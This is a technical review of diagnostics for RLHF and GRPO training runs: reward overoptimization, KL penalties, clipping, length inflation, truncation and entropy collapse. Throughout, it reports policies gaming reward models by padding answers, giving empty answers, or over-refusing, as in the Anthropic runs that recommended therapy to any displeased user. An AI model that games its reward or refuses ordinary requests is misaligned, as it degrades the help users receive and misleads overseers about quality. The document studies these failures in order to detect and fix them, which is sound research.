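Suppose every response starts with a score of 1. The mean rises to 1.5 if every score increases by 0.5, but also if 90% of scores stay at 1 and the other 10% jump to 6. The reward curve is the same in both cases. In the second, it is more likely that the reward model greatly overvalues something in a small share of responses than that those responses have become superb. A histogram of the scores distinguishes the two cases, as does a plot of the median and the 99th percentile.

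Zheng and colleagues argue that real improvement can raise reward only so far, and that the limit varies by prompt. On this view, the best checkpoint comes before the tail appears in the reward histograms, even though later checkpoints have higher mean reward. The rule is sensible, but their evidence for it is one set of histograms, and they don't propose a threshold.

A policy can also collapse without producing a tail, if the whole distribution shifts. In an early Anthropic project, policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues diagnosed the problem by comparing the policy's scores with those of the responses in the reward model's comparison data. On harmlessness prompts, the policy's average score was in the upper tail of that data, where the reward model had little training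 data, but on helpfulness prompts it was still well inside the normal range. The policy was overoptimized for harmlessness and undertrained for helpfulness, which a single mean over both kinds of prompt would have hidden. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

The comparison data had made the problem worse. For harmlessness, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but little about what makes an excellent reply to a harmful request, and refusing was enough to earn a top score.

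### What each remedy did to the curves

Reward scaling, which divides each reward by a running measure of spread, made no real difference to the curves.

Normalising and clipping the reward did more. The trainer subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation and cuts off the extremes:

r̃ = clip((r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ)

With δ = 0.3, a response 3 standard deviations above the mean gets the same reward as one 0.3 above it, so the policy gets no extra reward for reaching the long tail. If the scores are normally distributed, about three quarters of responses receive exactly +0.3 or −0.3, and the reward does little more than separate above-average responses from below-average ones. The run was stable for a while, but KL and the other metrics kept climbing, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that it too would collapse if training continued. Looser clipping gave higher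 reward late in the run and a policy that had changed more, but the higher reward didn't necessarily mean better answers. Clipping the advantages instead had similar effects but was harder to tune.

A likely reason this only delayed the problem is that the mean score each response has to beat rises along with the policy's scores, so the policy never stops being rewarded for exploiting the reward model.

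A later experiment gave even less encouraging results for normalisation and clipping. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and tested the two separately, clipping at one standard deviation from the running mean. After one pass through the data, a judge model preferred the policy's responses to the starting model's in 0.1% of cases with normalisation and in none with clipping, compared with 0.4% for plain PPO. The best method passed the gap between a response's score and a reference response's score through a sigmoid, so that further increases in the gap added less and less reward. This raised the win rate, after correcting for length, to 71%. Because the reference response doesn't change during training, this method limits how much reward the policy can gain.

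In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept PPO stable for long. With a per-token KL coefficient of 0.05, the training curves recovered late in the run instead of diverging. Response quality improved considerably while KL stayed almost at zero. The weaker the penalty, the higher the reward and the greater the drift. Clipping PPO's updates did not provide the same stability, and changing the clip range had little effect.

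The entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy to the objective, which counteracts the narrowing seen in pattern collapse. But the optimiser can raise entropy by making the text more random, so Zheng and colleagues had to cap the bonus. Changing the cap by 10% made training collapse. Even when the bonus worked, they saw no clear advantage over the KL penalty, which they recommend instead.

The researchers combined the best settings into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips the reward, adds the KL penalty, trains the value network before the policy starts to change, and mixes in some ordinary pretraining text. The run stayed stable for 10,000 steps. For the English version, annotators preferred the trained policy on 62% of harmlessness prompts and the starting model on 5%, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%.

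Even so, PPO reduced the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions on 52 subjects. Mixing in pretraining text made the drop smaller. A model can lose knowledge or comprehension even when its curves are stable and its win rate on conversation is good, so detecting the decline requires a separate test.

### Whether the KL penalty does more than stop a run early

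Zheng and colleagues call the KL penalty critical. But Gao and colleagues found that it only stopped the policy partway along the same quality curve it would have followed without the penalty, and Bai and colleagues thought their own penalty might be unnecessary.

Anthropic's experience has little bearing on a KL coefficient of 0.05, because Anthropic used 0.001. KL in its runs was usually below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually below 0.1 points of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 points corresponds to a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty at 100 nats would be 5 points, which corresponds to a preference of more than 99%.

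The disagreement with OpenAI is harder to settle. Zheng and colleagues used a larger policy, mostly Chinese data, and judgements from people and GPT-4 instead of a gold reward model. More importantly, the two teams made different comparisons, so their findings can both be true. Gao and colleagues found equal quality when they compared policies at equal KL. Zheng and colleagues compared runs over the same training period and found that those with a KL penalty stayed stable. If the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from the initial model, it can keep a run of fixed length stable without improving quality at a given KL.

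In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, human ratings were poor with KL coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. These results are good reasons to use a KL penalty, but they don't show that it works better than stopping training at the right moment.

A fairer test stops the unpenalised run early too. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, stopping each run according to its win rate on training prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano then preferred the policy's responses to reference responses on test prompts.

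| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RL with KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| RL with gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every size, even with early stopping. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength and the unpenalised run had no such setting to tune. The gradient penalty in the last row discourages large gradients without limiting KL. It is meant to steer the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward, where a slight change in the response would lose most of the score. It did best, so staying near the reference model is evidently not the only way to limit overoptimization.

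Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. On Reddit summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, these resets reached a 78% win rate according to the gold reward model, against 62% for a tuned fixed penalty. In theory, resetting the reference i times with coefficient β leads to the same optimal policy as a single run with coefficient β/i, so the gap suggests that how training approaches that policy also matters. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, though, the two methods tied at about 82%.

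The penalty can therefore change the path training takes as well as where it stops, at least in some set-ups. PPO's clipping may explain why Gao and colleagues saw no such effect. As they noted, clipping also slows the growth of KL from the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues used a form of GRPO with a single update per batch, in which clipping does nothing, so an explicit penalty may have a larger effect there. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

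A KL penalty gives no protection against some reward errors. Suppose that the reference model writes a certain kind of response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. A policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference model.

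The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested don't appear to have heavy tails. Scores from one 7-billion-parameter reward model on 16,000 ordinary chat responses were roughly normally distributed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only strings so improbable that using one of them in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. The long tail in Zheng and colleagues' run doesn't contradict this, because it appeared in the trained policy's scores, not the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails a KL penalty leads to good outcomes, but only if the reward error is independent of true quality, which they doubt.

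For RLHF with a learned reward model, the balance of evidence favours keeping a KL penalty, and most implementations still had one as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Choosing its strength is harder, because the effect of a KL coefficient depends on the scale of the reward. If rewards are clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3, a response can gain at most 0.6, and with a coefficient of 0.05, a KL of 12 nats cancels all of it. If rewards are unbounded, a pattern that earns 5 extra points offsets the penalty on 100 nats at the same coefficient.

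### The open reproduction at three model sizes

Huang and colleagues used the same coefficient of 0.05 in their summarisation runs, but it did not prevent overoptimization. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each. The penalised reward rose as intended. Judged quality improved with size, except in the two overoptimized 1-billion-parameter runs described earlier. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

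The KL curve revealed the failure in those two runs. Response length was unlikely to reveal it, because summaries were limited to 53 tokens. An engineer who expected to see all of Zheng and colleagues' signatures together would have missed the failure.

In the healthy runs, PPO's summaries were generally longer than those of the supervised models, and GPT-3.5 preferred longer summaries, either because it is biased towards length or because they cover more of the post. Huang and colleagues therefore compared summaries of similar length, measured relative to the human-written summary, and PPO still did better at every length. The same comparison showed that policies trained with reward whitening, which rescales rewards by their spread within a batch, did about as well as the rest at equal lengths. Whitening had appeared to reduce quality only because it made the summaries shorter.

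Neither Huang and colleagues' experiment nor Bai and colleagues' separates the effect of policy size from the quality of the scoring. Bai and colleagues also found their smaller models harder to stabilise, and had to cut some runs short. They suspected the cause was the reward model's training data, which came almost entirely from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small policy's writing was unfamiliar to the reward model from the start. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the reward model grew along with the policy, and the smallest reward model disagreed with GPT-3.5 more often than not.

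All the PPO policies that Zheng, Huang, Fu and their colleagues trained are small by current standards, and most date from 2023 and 2024. How often a much larger policy would collapse in this way is unknown. Repeat runs are also scarce. At 1 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues' settings produced both sound and broken policies when only the random seed differed. Zheng and colleagues report no repeats across seeds for their remedies, so some of the smaller differences between the remedies could be due to chance.

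## Runs in which responses grew longer without getting better

RLHF usually makes a model's answers longer. In Zheng and colleagues' PPO runs, this happened early in training under every variant, including the stable ones, and researchers had mostly dismissed it as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length accounted for most of the reward gain from RLHF on two of their three datasets.

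### Comparing responses of similar length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three datasets, using a separate reward model for each. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chat replies written by a language model, which got different prompts for the better and the worse reply (for example, an added request to be unhelpful for the worse one).

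To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. The gain at fixed length is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each bin. The rest of the gain comes from responses moving from shorter bins to longer ones.

For example, suppose that before training 80% of responses are short and score 0, while 20% are long and score 1, for a mean reward of 0.2. After training, 20% are short and 80% are long, and each kind scores 0.1 more, so the mean is 0.9. Mean reward has risen by 0.7, but the gain at fixed length is 0.1, or 14% of the total.

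| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Reward gain | Gain at fixed length | Share of gain at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Length accounts for about 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because PPO lengthened those answers so much that few length bins contained responses from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept WebGPT answers much shorter. Length then accounted for about 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 81% on RLCD. Stack may differ because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO. Technical questions may also depend more on content.

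### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what a response says:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared the policy's responses with the starting model's. The table gives the win rate, with average length in brackets.

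| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on the length formula did about as well as training on the reward models. Singhal and colleagues warn that the annotators may have been biased toward long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than training on the length formula did, with no significant gain in win rate.

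Training must have changed the text in some other way too, and Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is the reason. Padding and repetition would take the policy far from the reference model, so writing more descriptively may be the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty. Without the penalty, most of the improvement on RLCD and about half of it on WebGPT disappeared, which fits this explanation.

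The win rate rose in all three runs with a reward model, so it was impossible to tell from the win rate that the reward model was contributing so little beyond length.

### Changes to PPO and changes to the reward model

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: a stronger KL penalty, normalising the reward by its running mean and spread, leaving out responses above a length threshold, and subtracting a length penalty. On WebGPT, normalising the reward cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and annotators rated the responses about level with standard PPO's (49%). Leaving out long responses had a similar effect there, but reward did not rise when they did this on Stack and RLCD. Normalising the reward also lost to standard PPO on those two datasets. The stronger KL penalty lost on all three, and the length penalty worked only on RLCD.

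These changes mostly reduced how much reward the policy gained. In every run that trained successfully, responses still ended up longer than the starting model's, and length accounted for about the same share of the reward gain.

The source of the problem was the reward model. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data favoured length much less, since always choosing the longer response would match the labels 56%, 60% and 63% of the time. Singhal and colleagues followed individual comparisons through reward model training to see how a weak preference for length became a strong one. Length is easy to learn, and the reward models learned little else with confidence. They stayed close to undecided on most pairs, and where they were confident, they usually favoured the longer response,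 even when the label favoured the shorter one.

Fixing the reward model gave the best single result, but the method didn't work reliably. Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons so that, at each difference in length, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right on only 53% of pairs, and PPO couldn't improve its reward. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

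Adding pairs in which the worse response answered a different prompt taught the reward model to check relevance. This weakened the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets without reducing the reward model's accuracy. The resulting policy beat standard PPO on Stack with a 58% win rate, tied on WebGPT with much shorter answers, and lost on RLCD with longer ones.

### Taking length out of the reward

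Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built the correction into the reward model itself. Their reward model has two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict which response people preferred, as in an ordinary reward model. An additional loss

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

where ρ is the correlation within a batch, pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. RL then uses only the quality score.

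Chen and colleagues compared methods by training policies under many settings and plotting a judge's score against average response length. They considered a method better if it scored higher at the same length. The two-output reward model beat an ordinary one on this test, even when they tuned the ordinary one more extensively, including with reward clipping and length penalties. Subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward helped, but not as much. A stronger KL penalty limited length but lowered the score, much as Singhal and colleagues had found.

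People sometimes prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, so discarding the length score also discards some of that preference. A correlation of zero rules out only a linear relationship, so the quality score could still favour longer answers up to some point and shorter ones beyond it.

The cause of growing response length is easier to see when the reward is simple enough to read. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small formula to distinguish a policy's responses from demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, using eight features that included helpfulness, harmlessness and length. They then used the formula as the reward for a 3-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The formula had positive coefficients on length. When it was held fixed during training, the model's average response grew from 574 to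 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532.

Quality fell in this run. The fine-tuned model's win rate against the original model dropped from 79% before RL to 58% afterwards. When Wiliński and colleagues refitted the formula to the policy's latest responses during training, length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate reached 86%. Removing length from the formula's features also worked, giving a win rate of 84% even with a frozen formula.

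By the end of the frozen run, the formula scored the policy's responses above the demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons, although it was meant to recognise the demonstrations. Engineers can check for this warning sign in other RLHF runs by scoring a fixed set of good human answers with the reward model and tracking how far the policy's scores rise above theirs.

### When the loss favours long wrong answers

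Responses can also grow when the reward does not depend on length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this growth to GRPO's loss in training with verifiable rewards. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, then over the responses, so every response has the same total weight and each token in a longer response counts for less.

In an example group of four responses to one problem, two are right and two are wrong, with one short and one long of each. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the right responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The table compares GRPO with a plain average over all 2,200 tokens in the group.

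| Response | GRPO, per token | GRPO, whole response | All-token average, per token | All-token average, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.25 | +0.00045 | +0.045 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.00025 | +0.25 | +0.00045 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.25 | −0.00045 | −0.045 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.25 | −0.00045 | −0.45 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token of the short one. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly, and wrong answers get longer. Right answers get shorter because the reward per token is likewise larger in short ones. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), average response length rises when accuracy is low and falls when it is high. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025)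 describes the same effect on hard training questions, where the pressure towards longer responses lasts until the policy can solve most of the questions.

Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". (They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong.) Wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and reasoning performance did not drop. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. An RLHF run with PPO can therefore have this problem as well as a biased reward model.

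The effect seems to be fairly small in GRPO. *R²PO* (2026) reports response lengths on 100 grade-school mathematics problems at an early and a later GRPO checkpoint. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens while incorrect ones grew from 281 to 295, which fits the predicted pattern but is only a 5% increase on a small sample. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also calls the bias minor in GRPO, since the contributions of right and wrong responses roughly balance, and finds it much stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tests the cause more directly and finds that training on right and wrong responses together produces longer outputs than training on right ones alone. So the mechanism is real, but if responses double in length during a run, there is probably another cause as well.

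Averaging over all tokens removes the discount for long wrong answers, but Lambert warns that it can also favour long responses. In the table, the long right answer has ten times the total weight of the short one, and the long wrong answer has ten times the total penalty, so the effect on length depends on whether long responses tend to be right. Dr. GRPO also weights tokens equally, as policy gradient theory requires. Unlike Dr. GRPO, the all-token average has a divisor that changes with the number of tokens, so a batch of long responses gets a smaller update per token.

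### Doubled length in 2026, with and without length control

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with GRPO and a learned reward model. They passed the reward through the kind of sigmoid that had worked best for Fu and colleagues, but responses still doubled in length.

The policies were evaluated on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers. The Arena-Hard scores are not adjusted for length. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, meaning they estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Average token counts are in brackets.

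| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, rescaled reward | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, rescaled reward | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

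Standard GRPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model on both benchmarks, but the rescaled reward improved it more with almost no increase in length, so the extra thousand tokens per answer seem to have been unnecessary. The 4-billion-parameter model is more worrying because its Arena-Hard score rose by 19 points while its length-controlled score fell by 6. A team that looked only at Arena-Hard would have shipped a model that may be worse than the original. The reward model is a more likely cause than the GRPO objective, because the objective that Li and colleagues give doesn't divide by response length.

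The rescaled reward is

R′ = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the response's length and ℓ̄ the average length in its group. For mathematics, where R is 0 or 1, they set α to 0.33. A right answer of average length then earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

Subtracting a length penalty, the more obvious approach, cut length quickly in their experiments but reduced the task reward at every strength they tried. GRPO's normalisation helps explain the drop in reward. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels out the penalty's strength, so even a tiny penalty gives the shortest wrong answer a large positive advantage. With the rescaled reward, all eight earn 0 and the group has no effect.

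For chat, Li and colleagues needed an α of only 0.00133, which reduces the reward of a response twice the average length by about 0.27%. Normalisation probably also explains why such a small penalty was enough. The sigmoid pushes the scores of good responses close together, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences.

A single length curve can mislead. In their mathematics runs, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with standard GRPO, and its answers became longer on easier problems but shorter on harder ones. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, answers grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the much harder AIME 2024, they shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%.

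### Responses at the limit, and responses of one token

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model scored each response against a rubric, and the models were trained with GRPO to maximise that score, with no effective KL penalty and a limit of 5,000 tokens per response. Responses grew from about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial questions to about 4,900 on both. By the end, between 35% and 96% of responses hit the limit, depending on the run. In one run on financial questions, the share rose from 9% to 96%.

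This happened with every judge Plesner and colleagues used on those questions, so one bad judge can't be the cause. A longer response has more chances to meet the criteria in a rubric, and one that breaks off mid-sentence can still earn points for what came before. The researchers say they can't distinguish useful elaboration from exploitation of the reward with their data, but breaking off mid-sentence is a defect for the reader whatever the response scores.

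Truncation can also rise as accuracy falls. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) let a policy retry mathematics problems after a wrong answer, with one token budget shared between the attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, more than half of the attempts at a problem eventually exhausted the budget, compared with under 10% for standard GRPO. After about step 600, validation accuracy also fell more sharply than with standard GRPO. Accuracy fell with standard GRPO too, without a comparable rise in truncation, so truncation explains at most part of the drop.

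Length can also collapse. In one of Plesner and colleagues' runs on medical questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy went from 808 tokens per response at step 9 to about one at step 49. Its score fell from 0.29 before training to 0.03 at the end. The judge in this run agreed with stronger judges on only about half of the criteria. Plesner and colleagues don't establish the cause, but some criteria deduct points for mistakes, which an empty answer avoids. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the same judge did not collapse, so a bad judge isn't enough by itself to cause the collapse.

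A length penalty can cause a milder version of this problem. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that penalises correct answers by how many standard deviations their length exceeds the group's average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.5% on MATH500 with 1,265 tokens per answer, while standard GRPO scored 87.2% with 5,788. On AIME 2024 the two scored about the same, and answers stayed above 10,000 tokens. Answers to easy problems have similar lengths, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra tokens incur a large penalty. The policy learned to skip necessary steps on easy problems and still wrote needlessly long answers to hard ones.

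A run can also go wrong while response length stays steady. When Plesner and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the judge, responses grew slowly or hardly at all, but the 8-billion-parameter policy ended at 0.11 on the medical questions, down from 0.33.

### Telling useful growth from padding

Longer responses are justified when the extra tokens help the policy get more answers right. The usual example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a base model, and whose responses lengthened throughout training as its reasoning improved. Longer working could plausibly help a model solve harder problems, but length and accuracy can also rise together without one causing the other. Liu and colleagues found that the base model already wrote things like "wait" and "let's check" before any RL, and that R1-Zero did so more often, though responses containing such phrases were not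 necessarily more accurate. Li and colleagues' rescaled reward achieved higher accuracy than standard GRPO with far fewer tokens.

For open-ended answers, the most useful check is to compare the length-controlled win rate with the ordinary one. If both rise, the policy has probably improved. If only the ordinary one rises, as with Qwen3-4B, the judge is probably rewarding length. The length correction can undervalue an answer that is longer because it covers more.

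Reward at fixed length takes less work to measure, because it needs only the reward model and samples from before and after training. If it stays flat while mean reward climbs, the increase comes from longer responses. It can't show that quality has improved, because the scores come from the same reward model, and it requires enough responses of similar length from both policies. The correlation between reward and length among responses to a single prompt is also useful. A strong correlation suggests that the reward model is causing the growth in length, which changing how GRPO averages its loss won't fix.

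Teams that plot response length, including those that use it to monitor a run's general health as ByteDance's DAPO team does, should plot truncation rate beside it. If the truncation rate is high, they should raise the length limit or find out why responses don't finish before relying on the other checks.

When a program can check answers, plotting length separately for right and wrong responses helps identify a problem in the loss. If only the wrong responses grow, the first thing to check is GRPO's division of the loss by response length. If both grow and held-out accuracy rises, longer reasoning is the more likely explanation. The comparison has to be between responses to the same problem, because hard problems produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so a pooled plot would show longer wrong answers even if the loss had no length bias. GRPO samples several responses per problem,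 so the training log already has the data for this comparison.

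## Entropy collapse in ByteDance's DAPO run and later runs

GRPO learns by comparing several responses to the same prompt, so it learns nothing once the policy writes nearly the same response every time. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University had this problem while trying to match DeepSeek's results on competition mathematics. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team overcame it and includes the curves they monitor during training. The run used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, but the paper documents entropy collapse in more detail than most RLHF reports do.

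The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers, which a program can check reliably. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, plain GRPO reached 30%, while DeepSeek had reached 47% starting from the same model. During the GRPO run, the model's entropy fell quickly, and its responses to some prompts became nearly identical.

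### The curves that the DAPO team watches

Yu and colleagues watch response length, reward, entropy and the mean probability of the generated tokens.

Reward rose steadily in most of the DAPO experiments whatever the settings, and its final value often had little relation to accuracy on validation problems. The DAPO paper attributes this to overfitting, not overoptimization, so held-out problems are enough to reveal it, even with the same answer checker.

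The DAPO run gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the mean reward is twice the accuracy minus 1, and a mean of 0 means that half the answers are right. The final DAPO recipe also discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, so the mean reward on the remaining prompts no longer gives the accuracy on the whole training set. Teams that filter this way should log reward before the filter.

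The DAPO paper uses response length together with validation accuracy to judge whether a run is deteriorating. Longer responses leave room for more elaborate reasoning, but length can stall or fall for long stretches in a healthy run.

Entropy has to stay within a range, because the policy stops exploring when entropy is too low and tends to write gibberish or repeat itself when it is too high. The DAPO paper reports that, after the collapse was fixed, a slow rise in entropy went with better performance. Mean token probability moves in the opposite direction to entropy, so it is mostly useful as a check on the entropy curve.

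### How clipping holds back rare tokens

With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the policy samples its next batch. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1, and the same is true of any token above 0.83. Clipping therefore slows the rise of rare tokens that turn out to be useful, but does not stop the policy's usual choices from becoming more likely. In Yu and colleagues' run, the tokens that hit the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2.

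DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which allows the rare token's probability to rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch. These increases compound, so a token that hits the limit every time goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. DAPO leaves the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let the policy push some tokens' probabilities to zero, after which they could no longer be sampled.

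Clip-Higher kept entropy up. Its effect on accuracy is harder to pin down, because the team added its changes one after another:

| Change, in the order added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore truncated responses | 36% |
| Clip-Higher | 38% |
| Penalise responses close to the length limit | 41% |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| Discard all-right and all-wrong prompts | 50% |

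Clip-Higher added two points, less than the 3.3 points that one AIME problem counts for. The filter in the last row produced the largest gain. Part of that gain may depend on Clip-Higher, because the filter needs prompts on which some responses succeed and others fail, and such prompts are rare once the policy has collapsed. The table has no row for the filter without Clip-Higher, so it can't be used to test this.

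Other researchers have confirmed the effect on entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses the two limits separately and finds that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy, while clipping at the upper limit reduces it. Measurements in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* show that updates blocked by the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, and those blocked by the lower limit would mostly have reduced it.

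But clipping isn't the root cause of the collapse. The same paper reports a GRPO run with a single update per batch, where clipping has no effect. Entropy still fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with a sharp drop in the first 50 steps, and the curve looked much like the one for eight updates per batch.

### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the fall to a statistical link between how likely a token is and how much reward it brings. Their argument starts from the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. Raising the logit of token a changes entropy at a rate of

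−π(a) (log π(a) + H)

This is negative for a token that is likelier than usual for that position and positive for a rarer one. A basic policy-gradient update changes the logit by η π(a) A(a), where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. Multiplying the two and adding up over all tokens gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a) A(a))

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also have high advantage. The derivation in *CE-GPPO* (2025) makes one condition explicit, which is that advantages must average zero under the policy.

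Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The reward is 1 for the right token and 0 for the wrong one, and the advantage is the reward minus the mean reward.

| | Likely token is right | Rare token is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the likely token (0.9) | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage of the rare token (0.1) | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Covariance | +0.036 | −0.036 |
| Entropy change | −0.036 η | +0.036 η |

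Entropy starts at 0.325 nats. With η at 1, the exact result is 0.291 if the likely token is right and 0.362 if the rare one is. Entropy can therefore rise or fall. It usually falls because a reasonably good policy is right more often when it is confident, so the collapse has largely the same cause as the learning.

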